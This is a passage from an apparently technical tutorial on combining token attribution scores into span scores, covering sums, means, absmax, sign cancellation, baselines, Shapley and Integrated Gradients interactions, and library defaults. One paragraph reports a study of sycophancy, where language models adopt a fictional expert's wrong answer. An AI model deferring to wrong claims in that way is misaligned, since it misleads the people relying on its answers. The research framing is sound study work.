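They count embedding values rather than tokens, but the ratio is the same because every token in a model has the same number of embedding dimensions. With 768 dimensions, a one-token word has as many values as a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels. Both keep their full sum, while a word of $n$ tokens keeps $1/n$ of its sum. This is meant to stop groups with more features from appearing more important just because they are larger.

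If A, B and C were the only groups in the running example, B would be the smallest with three tokens, so $m = 3$. The scores would be $0.12 \times 3/4 = 0.09$ for A, 0.40 for B and $0.42 \times 3/7 = 0.18$ for C. The ranking is B, C, A, the same as for the mean. The two rankings match in any text because $m$ is the same for all its groups. In practice, most texts contain a one-token group, so $m = 1$ and the scores are the means. If $m$ differs between two texts, their scores are on different scales.

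The scaling is reasonable for measuring how concentrated the credit is, but it undervalues words with several subwords. If a method divides a word's credit among its subwords, having more of them doesn't inflate the sum. The DePass examples in the previous section allow a small check, because Hong and colleagues scored three names both as subwords and as single units.

| Word | Sum of subwords | Sum divided by number of subwords | Score as a single unit |
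|---|---|---|---|
| "Catalonia" | 7.43 | 3.72 | 6.38 |
| "Danielle" | 1.30 | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| "Darrieux" | 6.05 | 2.02 | 4.12 |

The sum is closer to the single-unit score in all three cases, though only narrowly for "Darrieux". Three words are too few to be conclusive, and the single-unit score is not known to be correct, but these results don't support dividing a word's score by its number of pieces.

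### Why some studies average

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* scores the influence of each sentence on each later sentence in its graph by averaging over all the token pairs that connect the two. With a sum, the score would grow with the product of the sentence lengths. If every token pair had the same score, two 20-token sentences (400 pairs) would score four times as high as two 10-token sentences (100 pairs). Averaging avoids this, but it also dilutes a link that depends on one name or number. Methods that perturb the input do not need to average, because they can replace a whole sentence and measure the effect directly.

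Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, asked a model that reads both images and text to describe 1,000 paintings. For each generated token, their attribution method produced a heat map of the parts of the image that supported it. To get one map for a phrase of several tokens, such as "loose brushwork", they averaged the tokens' maps at each position in the image.

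They informally compared averaging with two alternatives on some of the descriptions. Using only the first token's map could miss the most distinctive part of a phrase, which often comes later. Taking the maximum at each position made the highlighted area too large, because the combined map kept false peaks from individual tokens. Averaging gave the most coherent maps. They judged this by eye, without a numerical score, so the comparison is better evidence of the maps' readability than of their faithfulness.

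Averaging could also have distorted Fanelli and colleagues' main result, that phrases about style and mood drew on more diffuse areas of the image than phrases about objects. If style phrases were longer, averaging more maps might have made their combined map more diffuse. The researchers therefore compared phrases of the same length, and the categories kept the same order at every length. Any study that compares groups of spans after averaging can use this check.

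*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) aggregates token scores to decide which documents support a statement in a generated answer. With the maximum, a document qualifies if it contributes strongly to at least one token of the statement. The paper describes the mean as requiring a strong contribution to all of them. That description is slightly too strict, because scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 have the same mean as three scores of 0.3. When the researchers replaced their own aggregation rule with the maximum, performance fell by 0.69% to 19.16%. The effect of the mean varied with the dataset.

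### What Inseq, Captum and SHAP do by default

Inseq, Captum and the SHAP library all produce token scores for text, but they handle spans differently.

Inseq uses absmax by default, both for spans that the user specifies and for subwords that it merges automatically. Its documentation gives the example of scores 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1, which become −0.7. This keeps a span's score on the same scale as the token scores, whatever the span's length. However, for gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, Inseq first reduces each token's embedding dimensions with an $L_2$ norm. This makes all the token scores non-negative, so absmax becomes a plain maximum. Occlusion produces one signed score per token, so absmax keeps the sign of the score it selects.

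Version 0.3.3 of inseq changed the default for combining embedding dimensions from the sum to the norm, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*. The release notes give two reasons for the change. Norms had performed well on transformer models in work by Bastings and colleagues, and positive scores with a fixed total make each token's contribution easier to understand. To preserve completeness, an analyst must therefore override the defaults for both the dimensions and the span by choosing the sum, and turn off rescaling. The absmax default comes from documentation dated September 2025. Sarti and colleagues released version 0.7.0 with new aggregation options in February 2026, so it is safest to name the rule in the code.

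Inseq also combines the other quantities it can output alongside attribution scores. It multiplies token probabilities and adds cross-entropies, which is correct because a word's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. But it also multiplies the differences between two sets of token probabilities, which has no such justification. Suppose a word's two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 in one context, and 0.6 and 0.2 in another. The product of the differences is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, but the word's probability differs by $0.40 - 0.12 = 0.28$. If both differences were negative, their product would still be positive.

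Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch models, has a gradient-based tool for language models that sums over embedding dimensions to give one score per token. According to a comment in the code, this follows Integrated Gradients' own implementation. Analysts who want span-level scores must combine the token scores themselves. Captum's perturbation-based tool treats each token of ordinary text as a separate feature that is either present or absent. It also accepts a template that divides the prompt into segments, in which case each segment counts as one feature and gets a score directly, without an aggregation rule.

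The text plot in SHAP normally shows each token's score separately. It merges tokens only if the explanation contains hierarchical values, which record the joint effects of groups as well as the effects of single tokens. The default grouping threshold is 0.01. A copy of the plotting code on Hugging Face shows how it works:

1. Divide the size of a group's joint effect by the number of tokens in the group.
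2. Multiply the result by the threshold.
3. Merge the group if every effect inside its two halves is smaller than this value, again counting joint effects per token.

For two tokens with a joint effect of 1, the value is $1/2 \times 0.01 = 0.005$, so the plot merges them only if each has a separate effect smaller than 0.005. Most phrases will not meet this condition. A merged group's score is the sum of its parts, plus their joint effect, plus a share of the joint effects of any larger groups that contain it.

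The label on a merged group is easy to misread. A group of three tokens with a total score of 0.9 gets the label "0.9 / 3", and the reader has to divide to get the mean. The colour also represents the total, so a merged group can look much stronger than the single tokens beside it.

### Normalising before or after combining

Analysts often rescale scores so that they add up to 1 or fit a colour scale. Dividing every token score in a text by the same positive number divides every span score by that number under all six rules, so the ranking of spans stays the same, but it can change which spans pass a fixed cut-off. Dividing by the total absolute token score of 2.10 before summing gives "warm and funny" a score of 0.19. Summing first and then dividing by the spans' total of 0.94 gives it 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.3, the phrase counts as important only in the second case.

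Normalised token scores can also produce span scores that don't add up to 1. If the absolute token scores in the running example are normalised to total 1, taking the largest in each span gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.03. These add up to about 0.42, so it would be wrong to display them as percentages of the explanation. Normalising the span scores restores a total of 1, but they are then shares of the summed maxima, not of the output.

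Some transformations do change the ranking. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* clips negative scores to 0 and then divides by the total, because negative values would make the influence passing through its graph unstable. Whether clipping comes before or after averaging can also change the ranking. Clipping the token scores of "not at all bad" first changes the −0.58 to 0 and gives a mean of 0.18, above the 0.13 for "warm and funny". Averaging first gives 0.03, which clipping leaves unchanged. Taking absolute values or replacing scores with ranks can have similar effects.

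Dividing token scores by their signed total can inflate them when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If a text consisted only of "not at all bad", dividing by the signed total of 0.12 would give "not" a score of 5.17 and "bad" a score of −4.83. The sum of absolute values is a safer divisor because its terms can't cancel.

Scaling has a larger effect when an analyst averages explanations from several models or runs. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* compared dividing each explanation by its $L_2$ norm, its sum of absolute values or its largest absolute score, and replacing the scores with ranks. All four methods kept each explanation's top features the same but could change the average. Suppose one run gives two spans scores of 10 and 8, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The raw averages are 5.05 and 4.45, so the first span ranks higher. Dividing each run's scores by their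 sum before averaging gives about 0.33 and 0.67, so the second span ranks higher. Raw averages suit scores whose sizes are comparable, such as changes in the same probability. Scaling first gives each run equal weight, even a run in which the output barely changed.

### Choosing a rule

The sum is the best default for signed scores from a method that satisfies completeness, especially for merging subwords and for reporting how much of a prediction each passage accounts for. The span's length should appear beside the sum so that readers can tell when the total comes from many small scores.

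The mean is useful for comparing how concentrated the credit is in phrases or sentences of different lengths, though it works best when the lengths are similar. It is a poor way to merge subwords. If a long passage may contain only one or two important words, the mean of the top $k$ scores is a better choice, provided that the analyst fixes a small $k$ in advance and wants only positive evidence.

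Absmax suits a search for trigger words, but the report should name the token that supplied the score, since the score in "not at all bad: +0.62" belongs to "not" alone. The plain maximum gives the same result when scores cannot be negative. The sum of absolute values and the $L_2$ norm are good for finding passages that deserve closer inspection, because strong positive and negative scores cannot cancel. The sum of absolute values is easier to divide among spans, while the norm gives less weight to a long run of small scores. Neither shows whether a passage supported or opposed the prediction.

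## Handling opposite signs within a span

In "not at all bad", "not" scores +0.62 and "bad" scores −0.58, but the whole phrase sums to +0.12. The sum is correct as the phrase's total credit, but a reader who sees only +0.12 will probably conclude that the phrase hardly mattered. That conclusion may be right or wrong, depending on why the signs differ.

### A quick check for cancellation

To find the affected spans, divide the size of the net sum by the sum of absolute values:

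$$c = \frac{\left|\sum_i a_i\right|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

The ratio $c$ is 1 when no two scores have opposite signs and 0 when the scores cancel completely. It is 0.12/1.28 = 0.09 for span A and 1 for spans B and C. The scores whose sign has the smaller total magnitude make up $(1-c)/2$ of the span's total magnitude, which is 45% for the negative scores in span A.

A low ratio can come from scores that are all close to zero. Scores of +0.01 and −0.01 give a ratio of 0, so the sum of absolute values should be reported with it. Long spans also tend to have low ratios by chance. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, the ratio would typically be around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.5 for four tokens and 0.1 for 100. A ratio of 0.09 is therefore more notable in a short phrase than in a long paragraph.

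### Why the signs may differ

One possibility is that the model combines the words into a meaning that none of them has alone. In "not at all bad", the word "bad" is part of a compliment. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of "very little positive" in a negative review, where highlighting only "positive" would be misleading. An attribution method still has to divide the joint effect among the words by some convention. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that, when both inputs to a multiplication change, splits the joint part of the change equally between them. The separate signs of "not" and "bad" may partly reflect such a convention.

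A span can also contain real evidence on both sides. "Slow but funny" gives one reason to dislike a film and one to like it. Sun and colleagues created sharper conflicts by giving language models two passages with different answers. In one example, one passage places a football club's headquarters in Ankara and the other places it in Calgary. If the target is the answer "Ankara", a span that covers both passages could well contain strong scores of both signs.

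Noise and flaws in the attribution method are a third source of conflict. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. For the 20 words with the most positive or most negative average scores under Integrated Gradients, a Shapley-based method gave the same sign for only 11, and about ten would match by chance. "Cookies" had a positive average under Integrated Gradients and a negative one under the Shapley-based method. The Shapley-based method also scored "reach" as positive and "reaching" as negative.

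Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a different problem in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Integrated Gradients changes the input gradually, which can make the model switch sub-networks partway through. The scores then fell well short of completeness, and holding the choice of sub-networks fixed greatly reduced the error.

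Finally, the target or baseline may not fit the question. Someone who wants to know why a model classified a review as positive rather than negative might explain the positive logit alone. Words that lower both logits equally would then get negative scores, although they favour neither class.

### Deleting each word, then the whole span

After the usual completeness check, it helps to recompute the scores with another random seed or another attribution method. If the signs change, there may be no real conflict between the tokens in the span to explain.

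If the signs are stable, the next step is to delete each word separately and then the whole span. The table shows three invented patterns for span A. A positive number means the positive-review score fell. Deleting "at" or "all" alone has no effect.

| How the model uses the words | Delete "not" | Delete "bad" | Delete span A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines them | +0.70 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Treats them as separate evidence | +0.60 | −0.55 | +0.05 |
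| Uses neither | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

When the model combines the words, the effects of deleting each word separately add up to 1.00, far more than the 0.15 effect of deleting the whole span. Deleting "bad" lowers the score even though its attribution is negative, perhaps because "not" then seems to apply to "warm and funny". When the model treats the words as separate evidence, the effects of the single deletions add up to the effect of deleting the span. If no deletion has much effect, the large token scores are suspect.

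When two parts of a span have opposite effects that nearly cancel, deleting only the whole span would miss the evidence from each part. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* when they divide a model's weights into components. Two components that push the output in opposite directions may be removable together but not separately. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

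A small deletion effect doesn't always mean that the model didn't use the deleted words, since "warm and funny" alone might keep the probability of a positive review near 1. Measuring the logit instead of the probability, or repeating the test without "warm and funny", can reveal an effect hidden by this ceiling. Repeating the test with neutral words in place of the deleted ones guards against effects caused by odd wording.

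The dementia model failed a test of this kind. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the 5% of tokens with the most positive scores, which should have clearly lowered the predicted probability of dementia but lowered it by only 0.008 on average. In a second test, restoring the masked tokens should have raised the probability, but it fell by 0.019. Two ordinary classifiers with the same BERT backbone responded in the expected direction in both tests. A positive score in the dementia model was therefore weak evidence that a word supported the diagnosis.

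### Changing the baseline or the target

The sign of a token's attribution score depends on the baseline that replaces the token. Suppose the target is 0.3 with "bad" in the sentence, 0.8 with a vector of zeros in its place and 0.2 with a padding token. The effect of "bad" is then −0.5 relative to zeros but +0.1 relative to padding. Liang and colleagues use the end-of-sequence token as their baseline, so they describe support and opposition as relative to that token. If the sign of "bad" stays the same across several reasonable baselines, the choice of baseline is unlikely to be the cause of the opposite signs within the span.

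A contrastive target, such as the positive logit minus the negative logit, can show whether the choice of target caused the conflict. For Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion, a token's contrastive score is simply its score for the first output minus its score for the second, provided that the baseline is the same. Suppose that the −0.58 on "bad" explains the positive logit:

| Score of "bad" for the negative logit | Contrastive score | Interpretation |
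|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | −1.08 | "Bad" favours the negative class |
| −0.56 | −0.02 | "Bad" lowers both logits and favours neither class |

In the second row, the apparent conflict with "not" came from the choice of target. This test adds no information if the target is a probability and there are only two classes, because the two probabilities sum to 1. Each token's score for one class is then the negative of its score for the other, so the contrast just doubles every score.

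The difference between a language model's logits for two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to explain why a model wrote a wrong token instead of a better one. The paper argues that subtracting one logit from the other removes computation that both tokens share and that is unrelated to the error.

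To choose the second token, Tan and colleagues find the earliest token at which the answer goes wrong, then look for an alternative that puts the model back on a correct path. They require a logit difference above 1, which means the wrong token is more than 2.7 times as probable as the alternative. Only 17% of failures on a benchmark of agent tasks and 41% on a mathematics benchmark yielded a suitable pair. The resulting explanations were informative for some failures but not for others.

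### Five ways to settle the conflict

The analyst still has to decide what to report for the span. These are the main options for span A:

| Rule | Result for span A | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Net sum | +0.12 | The strength of the two opposing scores |
| Absmax | +0.62 | "Bad", and the fact that there is a conflict |
| Majority sign | Positive, by three tokens to one | The size of every score |
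| Absolute magnitude | 1.28 | Whether the span supported or opposed the target |
| Separate totals | +0.70 and −0.58 | Which words supplied the totals, and whether they work together |

Absmax can be unstable when two opposing scores are similar in size. If "not" scored 0.57 instead of 0.62, the result for span A would jump from +0.62 to −0.58.

The majority-sign rule is the weakest. In span A, the majority is positive only because of "at" and "all", which score just 0.04 each. The result also depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer split "bad" into four subwords with negative scores, the majority would become negative by four to three, even if the total score of "bad" stayed the same.

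Absolute values suit tasks in which the direction of influence doesn't matter. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, look for important words that a model's written explanation of its answer may have overlooked. They take the absolute value of a word's score for each answer token before adding up the scores, partly because a strong influence in either direction shows that the word is important and partly to prevent cancellation. If a word scored +0.5 for one answer token and −0.5 for the next, its total would be 1.0 rather than 0. The five highest-scoring words then go back to the model as feedback. A reader who wants to know which words supported the answer would also need the signs.

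Separate positive and negative totals preserve the most information, because both the net sum (0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12) and the absolute magnitude (0.70 + 0.58 = 1.28) can be calculated from them. They are the best default for any span with a low cancellation ratio. They can still mislead when the meaning depends on how words combine. For example, "−0.58" looks like evidence against the film even if the model treated "not at all bad" as praise. In that case, the explanation should also give the effect of deleting the whole phrase.

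### Signed and absolute means in the dementia study

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde reported both a signed and an absolute mean for each word. The signed mean indicates whether a word tends to support or oppose a dementia prediction, while the absolute mean measures how strongly it contributes regardless of direction. They averaged over all occurrences of a word in 48 transcripts and over five training runs, so any cancellation is between occurrences rather than within a phrase. Dividing the size of the signed mean by the absolute mean still gives the cancellation ratio, so the same check applies.

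| Word | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lid" | −0.140 | 0.146 | 0.96 |
| "okay" | −0.518 | 0.578 | 0.90 |
| "reach" | +0.254 | 0.337 | 0.75 |
| "cookies" | +0.113 | 0.298 | 0.38 |

"Lid" counted against the dementia prediction fairly consistently, while "cookies" often had strong scores of either sign. The signed mean for "cookies" had a standard deviation of 0.191 across training runs, which was larger than the mean. So some of the disagreement in sign probably came from differences between runs, not from the word's context.

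Cancellation was common among the 163 words frequent enough to analyse. Half of the signed means lay between −0.017 and +0.015, but three-quarters of the absolute means were at least 0.043. At least a quarter of the words therefore had a ratio of signed to absolute mean of about 0.4 or less, ignoring sign. Many of these words would have looked unimportant from their signed means alone.

When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the tokens with the largest absolute scores, the predicted probability of dementia sometimes rose, because many of those tokens had counted against the diagnosis. This happened in all three models they compared. Ranking by absolute value can identify influential words, but it doesn't show whether removing them will raise or lower the output.

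### Dropping negative scores before combining

Some studies set negative scores to zero before adding up the rest. In the running example, this raises the total from 0.94 to 1.52, so the scores no longer account for the change in the model's output. Span A's share rises from 13% to 46%, which moves the span from last place to first. The span totals now measure how much support each span contains, ignoring any opposition.

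Counting only positive scores can also make a long passage seem supportive when its scores are pure noise. If the scores are independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the positive part averages $0.4\sigma$ per token. A passage of 100 such tokens has an expected positive total of $40\sigma$, while its net sum is typically within about $10\sigma$ of zero.

Direct comparisons of sign rules are rare. The clearest recent one is by Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a fictional expert, and used Integrated Gradients to calculate what share of the combined score for the question and the expert text came from the expert text. With positive scores only, 57 of 75 configurations showed a significant difference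 in this share between answers that followed the expert and answers that resisted, compared with 31 with net sums.

Part of the gap may come from dividing by a signed total, which makes the score unstable when that total is close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues cite this instability as one reason to avoid net scores, but they did not test a net score divided by the sum of absolute values. They also judged the measure by how well it separated two kinds of answer, not by how faithfully it described the model.

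Nguyen and colleagues also defend dropping negative scores. About half of all tokens had them, but the most negative tokens were overwhelmingly punctuation and function words, with no meaningful keywords among the top 25 for any model. This argument is reasonable for their prompts, but it doesn't apply to film reviews, where dropping negative scores would delete the −0.58 on "bad".

Liang and colleagues use signed token scores that add up to the measured change in a response's log-probability, and they note that the scores keep this meaning when summed over sentences. But to rank sentences by how well they supported an answer, they summed only the positive scores. On 48 questions that require several facts, the top-ranked sentences, limited to 30% of the text, contained every supporting fact in 85% of cases for one model and 96% for another. Liang and colleagues did not report the same test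 with net sums, so these results don't show whether dropping the negative scores helped. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare all five rules on the same spans.

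## When adding token scores gives the wrong score for a span

Completeness fixes only the total of all the token scores in a text. The sum of a span's token scores can therefore differ from a direct measurement of the span, even if every token score is computed correctly. Two examples that can be worked out by hand show how this happens.

### "Not bad" as the whole text

Suppose a model reads a text of only two words and gives these invented outputs:

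| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −1 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

The phrase is the whole text, so its score should be +1, the full change from the baseline.

Shapley values average each token's contribution over the two possible orders. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "bad" then adds 1. If "bad" comes first, it adds −1 and "not" then adds 2. The averages are +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

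Gradient-based methods also need the outputs between these four points. Let $n$ and $b$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and let

$$f(n, b) = -b + 2nb.$$

The derivatives are $2b$ for "not" and $-1 + 2n$ for "bad". Along the straight line from the baseline, $n = b = \alpha$, so Integrated Gradients gives $\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 1$ for "not" and $\int_0^1 (-1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0$ for "bad".

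Removing "not" lowers the output from +1 to −1, and removing "bad" lowers it from +1 to 0, so occlusion gives "not" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 1. Gradient times input gives the same scores, because the derivatives at $n = b = 1$ are also 2 and 1.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Integrated Gradients | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Occlusion | +2 | +1 | +3 |
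| Gradient times input | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Each word alone | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The interaction between the words explains the three different sums. Separately, the words contribute 0 and −1, but together they produce +1, so the interaction contributes +2. Deleting either word removes the interaction, so occlusion counts it twice: −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. Scoring each word alone leaves it out. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients each split it equally between the two words, so adding the word scores from either method counts it once.

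Gradient times input matches occlusion here only because $f$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. The function $-b + 2n^2b$ has the same four outputs as $f$, but its gradient-times-input scores are 4 for $n$ and 1 for $b$. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and −1/3, which still add up to 1.

The Shapley value of 0 for "bad" does not mean that the model ignored the word. It is the average of −1 and +1.

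No token scores can match every deletion in this example, because "not" would need a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 1, but the two would have to add up to 1. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the missing property Sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores add up to the effect of deleting the set. Occlusion has it for $n = 1$, and completeness is the case where $n$ covers the whole input. Ancona and colleagues proved that occlusion, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and two related methods have it for all $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. One of their models, a very shallow network for film reviews, came close to behaving linearly. All the methods agreed on this model, and their summed scores tracked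 the deletion effects for sets of almost any size. Unlike today's language models, a model that shallow treats each word nearly independently of its context.

### "New York" inside "New York Times"

In the second case, the span is only part of the text. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the text contains "New", "York" and "Times", and 0 otherwise, and we want a score for "New York".

When the three tokens are separate players, whichever token is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each token is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the scores for "New" and "York" sum to 2/3. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because the output is the product of three variables, and $\int_0^1 \alpha^2 \, d\alpha = 1/3$.

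If "New York" is treated as one player, there are only two players. Each is last in half of the orders, so the phrase has a Shapley value of 1/2. Deleting the phrase lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its deletion effect is 1.

| Question about "New York" | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much credit do its tokens receive if every token enters separately? | 2/3 |
| How much credit does it receive if it enters as a unit? | 1/2 |
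| How far does the output fall if it disappears? | 1 |
| How far does the output rise if it appears alone? | 0 |

All these answers are correct. The first two divide the same total of 1, one among tokens and the other among phrases. Dividing it among tokens gives "New York" 2/3 because it has two of the three tokens. Dividing it among phrases gives "New York" and "Times" 1/2 each, which is reasonable since the output needs both. The deletion effect matters to someone about to cut the phrase. It does not divide a total, so "New York" and "Times" each have a deletion effect of 1. The 1/2 is the right score for a chart that splits the prediction among phrases, and the 2/3 is right for a chart that splits it among tokens and then groups them for display.

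The total of 2/3 also depends on the tokenizer. If "New York" were one token, its score would be 1/2. If it were four tokens and the model needed all of them, their scores would add up to 4/5.

Analysts who want token scores that add up to the phrase score can use the Owen value, which divides the total among groups, then divides each group's share among its members. "New" and "York" would get 1/4 each, and "Times" would get 1/2.

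Summed scores are even less informative about small changes to a phrase, such as replacing a word with another that has a similar embedding. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that a token's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. For any combination of token scores and additive behaviour near the input, a sufficiently rich class of models contains a model with both. A model's output could therefore be very sensitive to small changes in a span whose scores sum to zero.

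### Which interactions make the sum and the group value differ

We can write any output as the sum of a baseline output, a separate effect for each token, and an interaction for every set of two or more tokens. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) shows how Shapley values divide these terms for a model's overall accuracy, and the same algebra applies to a single prediction. A token receives all of its separate effect, half of each two-token interaction that includes it, a third of each three-token interaction, and so on. A group treated as one player keeps every interaction among its own tokens, and each interaction with other groups is split equally among the groups involved.

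| Tokens in the interaction | Share in the span's sum | Share as one player |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both in the span | 1 | 1 |
| Two, one in the span | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three, two in the span | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Three, one in the span and two in another group | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Three, each in a different group | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The sum is therefore correct for interactions that stay inside the span, which is why it gave the right score for "not bad", and for interactions between one token in the span and one outside. It can differ from the score for the whole span only if an interaction involves at least three tokens and crosses the span's boundary, as in "New York Times". Au and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two values to measure such interactions, though interactions with opposite effects could cancel.

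Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) to argue that Shapley values can mislead. With a baseline of zeros, all three variables score 1, yet changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$. They propose giving interacting features a single joint score, which would be 2 for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The separate scores also add up to 2, so an analyst who had already chosen that pair as a span would get the same score by adding. For "New York Times", their method would put all three words in one set with a score of 1, which describes the model well but gives no score for "New York".

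Subtracting a span's contribution alone from its deletion effect gives the total of all interactions that cross the span's boundary. This check needs only four model outputs. For "New York", the total is 1 − 0 = 1. If deleting "not at all bad" from the running example lowered the output by 0.15, and the phrase alone raised it by 0.10, the crossing interactions would total 0.05. A large difference is a sign that the span's score depends on which question it is meant to answer. A small difference is weaker evidence that the choice of question doesn't matter, because positive and negative interactions can cancel here too.

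### When the two values must agree

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give two conditions that together guarantee agreement. The model must be additive across the groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$, so that

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(x_{G_i}),$$

where each $f_i$ uses only the features in its own group. The groups must also be statistically independent, so that knowing the features in one tells us nothing about those in another. Under these conditions, the sum of a group's separate Shapley values equals its Shapley value as one player, and both equal the change in $f_i$ when the group's features become known.

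The second condition matters because Jullum and colleagues represent missing features by averaging the output over the values those features are likely to take, given the features that are present. If "New" and "York" are in different groups, "New" makes "York" more likely, so the presence of one group changes the values filled in for the other. A fixed baseline, such as padding tokens, removes this dependence, so additivity across groups is then enough.

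Jullum and colleagues say that real applications rarely meet both conditions. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, they used simulations to see what happens without them. They divided ten normally distributed features into either three groups (of four, four and two) or five pairs, and varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9. At each setting, they averaged the absolute difference between the sum and the group value over 100 test cases. Some models had a linear base and others added up cosines of the features. Each kind was tested without interactions, with interactions inside groups, and with interactions across groups.

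| Model | Difference with independent features | Effect of stronger correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no interactions | Close to zero | Difference grows |
| Linear, interactions inside groups | Close to zero | Difference grows |
| Linear, interactions across groups | Close to zero | Difference grows |
| Cosine, no interactions | Close to zero | Difference grows |
| Cosine, interactions inside groups | Close to zero | Difference grows |
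| Cosine, interactions across groups | Large | No further growth |

The third row fits the algebra above because the linear model multiplied pairs of features from different groups, such as $x_1x_5$. Each group receives half of a pairwise interaction whether we add the feature scores or score the group directly.

The large difference in the last row is unexpected. The cosine model's interactions had the form $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$, which is more complicated but still involves only two features at a time. When features are independent, pairwise interactions of any form should cancel, so the difference should be zero. The large difference could come from sampling error or a mistake in the code, so it is poor evidence that nonlinear interactions between pairs of words make sums unreliable.

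In another experiment, Jullum and colleagues fixed the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied it between groups. The differences were small when groups were weakly correlated with each other, despite the strong correlation inside them. With three groups, any increase in the correlation between them widened the difference, but with five pairs only a strong correlation did. This is a reason to keep closely related words in the same span, at least for methods that fill gaps with likely words. The experiment used ten normally distributed features, which are very unlike a sentence, so the sizes of these differences do not carry over to text.

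Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, since it is not a true Shapley value for the groups and takes longer to compute. In the running example, treating spans A, B and C as units leaves eight players (the three spans and the five remaining tokens), which cuts the number of subsets from 524,288 to 256. This reduction doesn't matter for Integrated Gradients, which doesn't evaluate subsets.

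### How large the error can become

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, asked how well any set of single-feature scores could predict the effects of all possible deletions. For scores $\alpha_i$ and a deleted set $S$, they define the deletion error as

$$\left| f(x) - f(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \right|,$$

where $x_{\neg S}$ is the input without $S$, and they add up this error over every subset.

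One of their examples is "New York Times", where each word is a feature. Deleting any word or combination of words lowers the output by 1, so ideal scores would add up to 1 for each of the seven non-empty subsets. Shapley values give each word 1/3, which is off by 2/3 for each single word and 1/3 for each pair, a total error of 3. Giving each word 1/2 is off by 1/2 for each single word, exact for each pair and off by 1/2 for all three words, a total error of 2. This is the smallest possible total, but the scores break completeness because they add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

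You et al. proved that a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, gives a lower bound on this total for a product of any number of features. They solved it for 2 to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. An early version of the paper stated the curve as an approximate theorem for up to 20 features, but a later version calls the exponential growth a conjecture.

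For the product, a short calculation settles the matter. All the features play the same role and the error is convex, so equal scores are among the best. The smallest possible total for $d$ features is then

$$\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1,$$

which is 2 for three features and 184,755 for 20. This does grow exponentially. But the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so the average error per subset falls, from 0.25 with three features to 0.18 with 20. The result means that single-token scores cannot pass every deletion test. It does not mean that a typical span's sum gets exponentially worse in longer texts.

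Insertion tests, which start from an empty input and add features, give a milder result. For a single product, scores of zero are right for every subset except the full set, so the total error is at most 1. You et al. therefore used the sum of two products that share a third of the features. They again proved a computable lower bound on the error and conjectured that it grows exponentially, but much more slowly this time. With 18 features, scores of zero give a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets.

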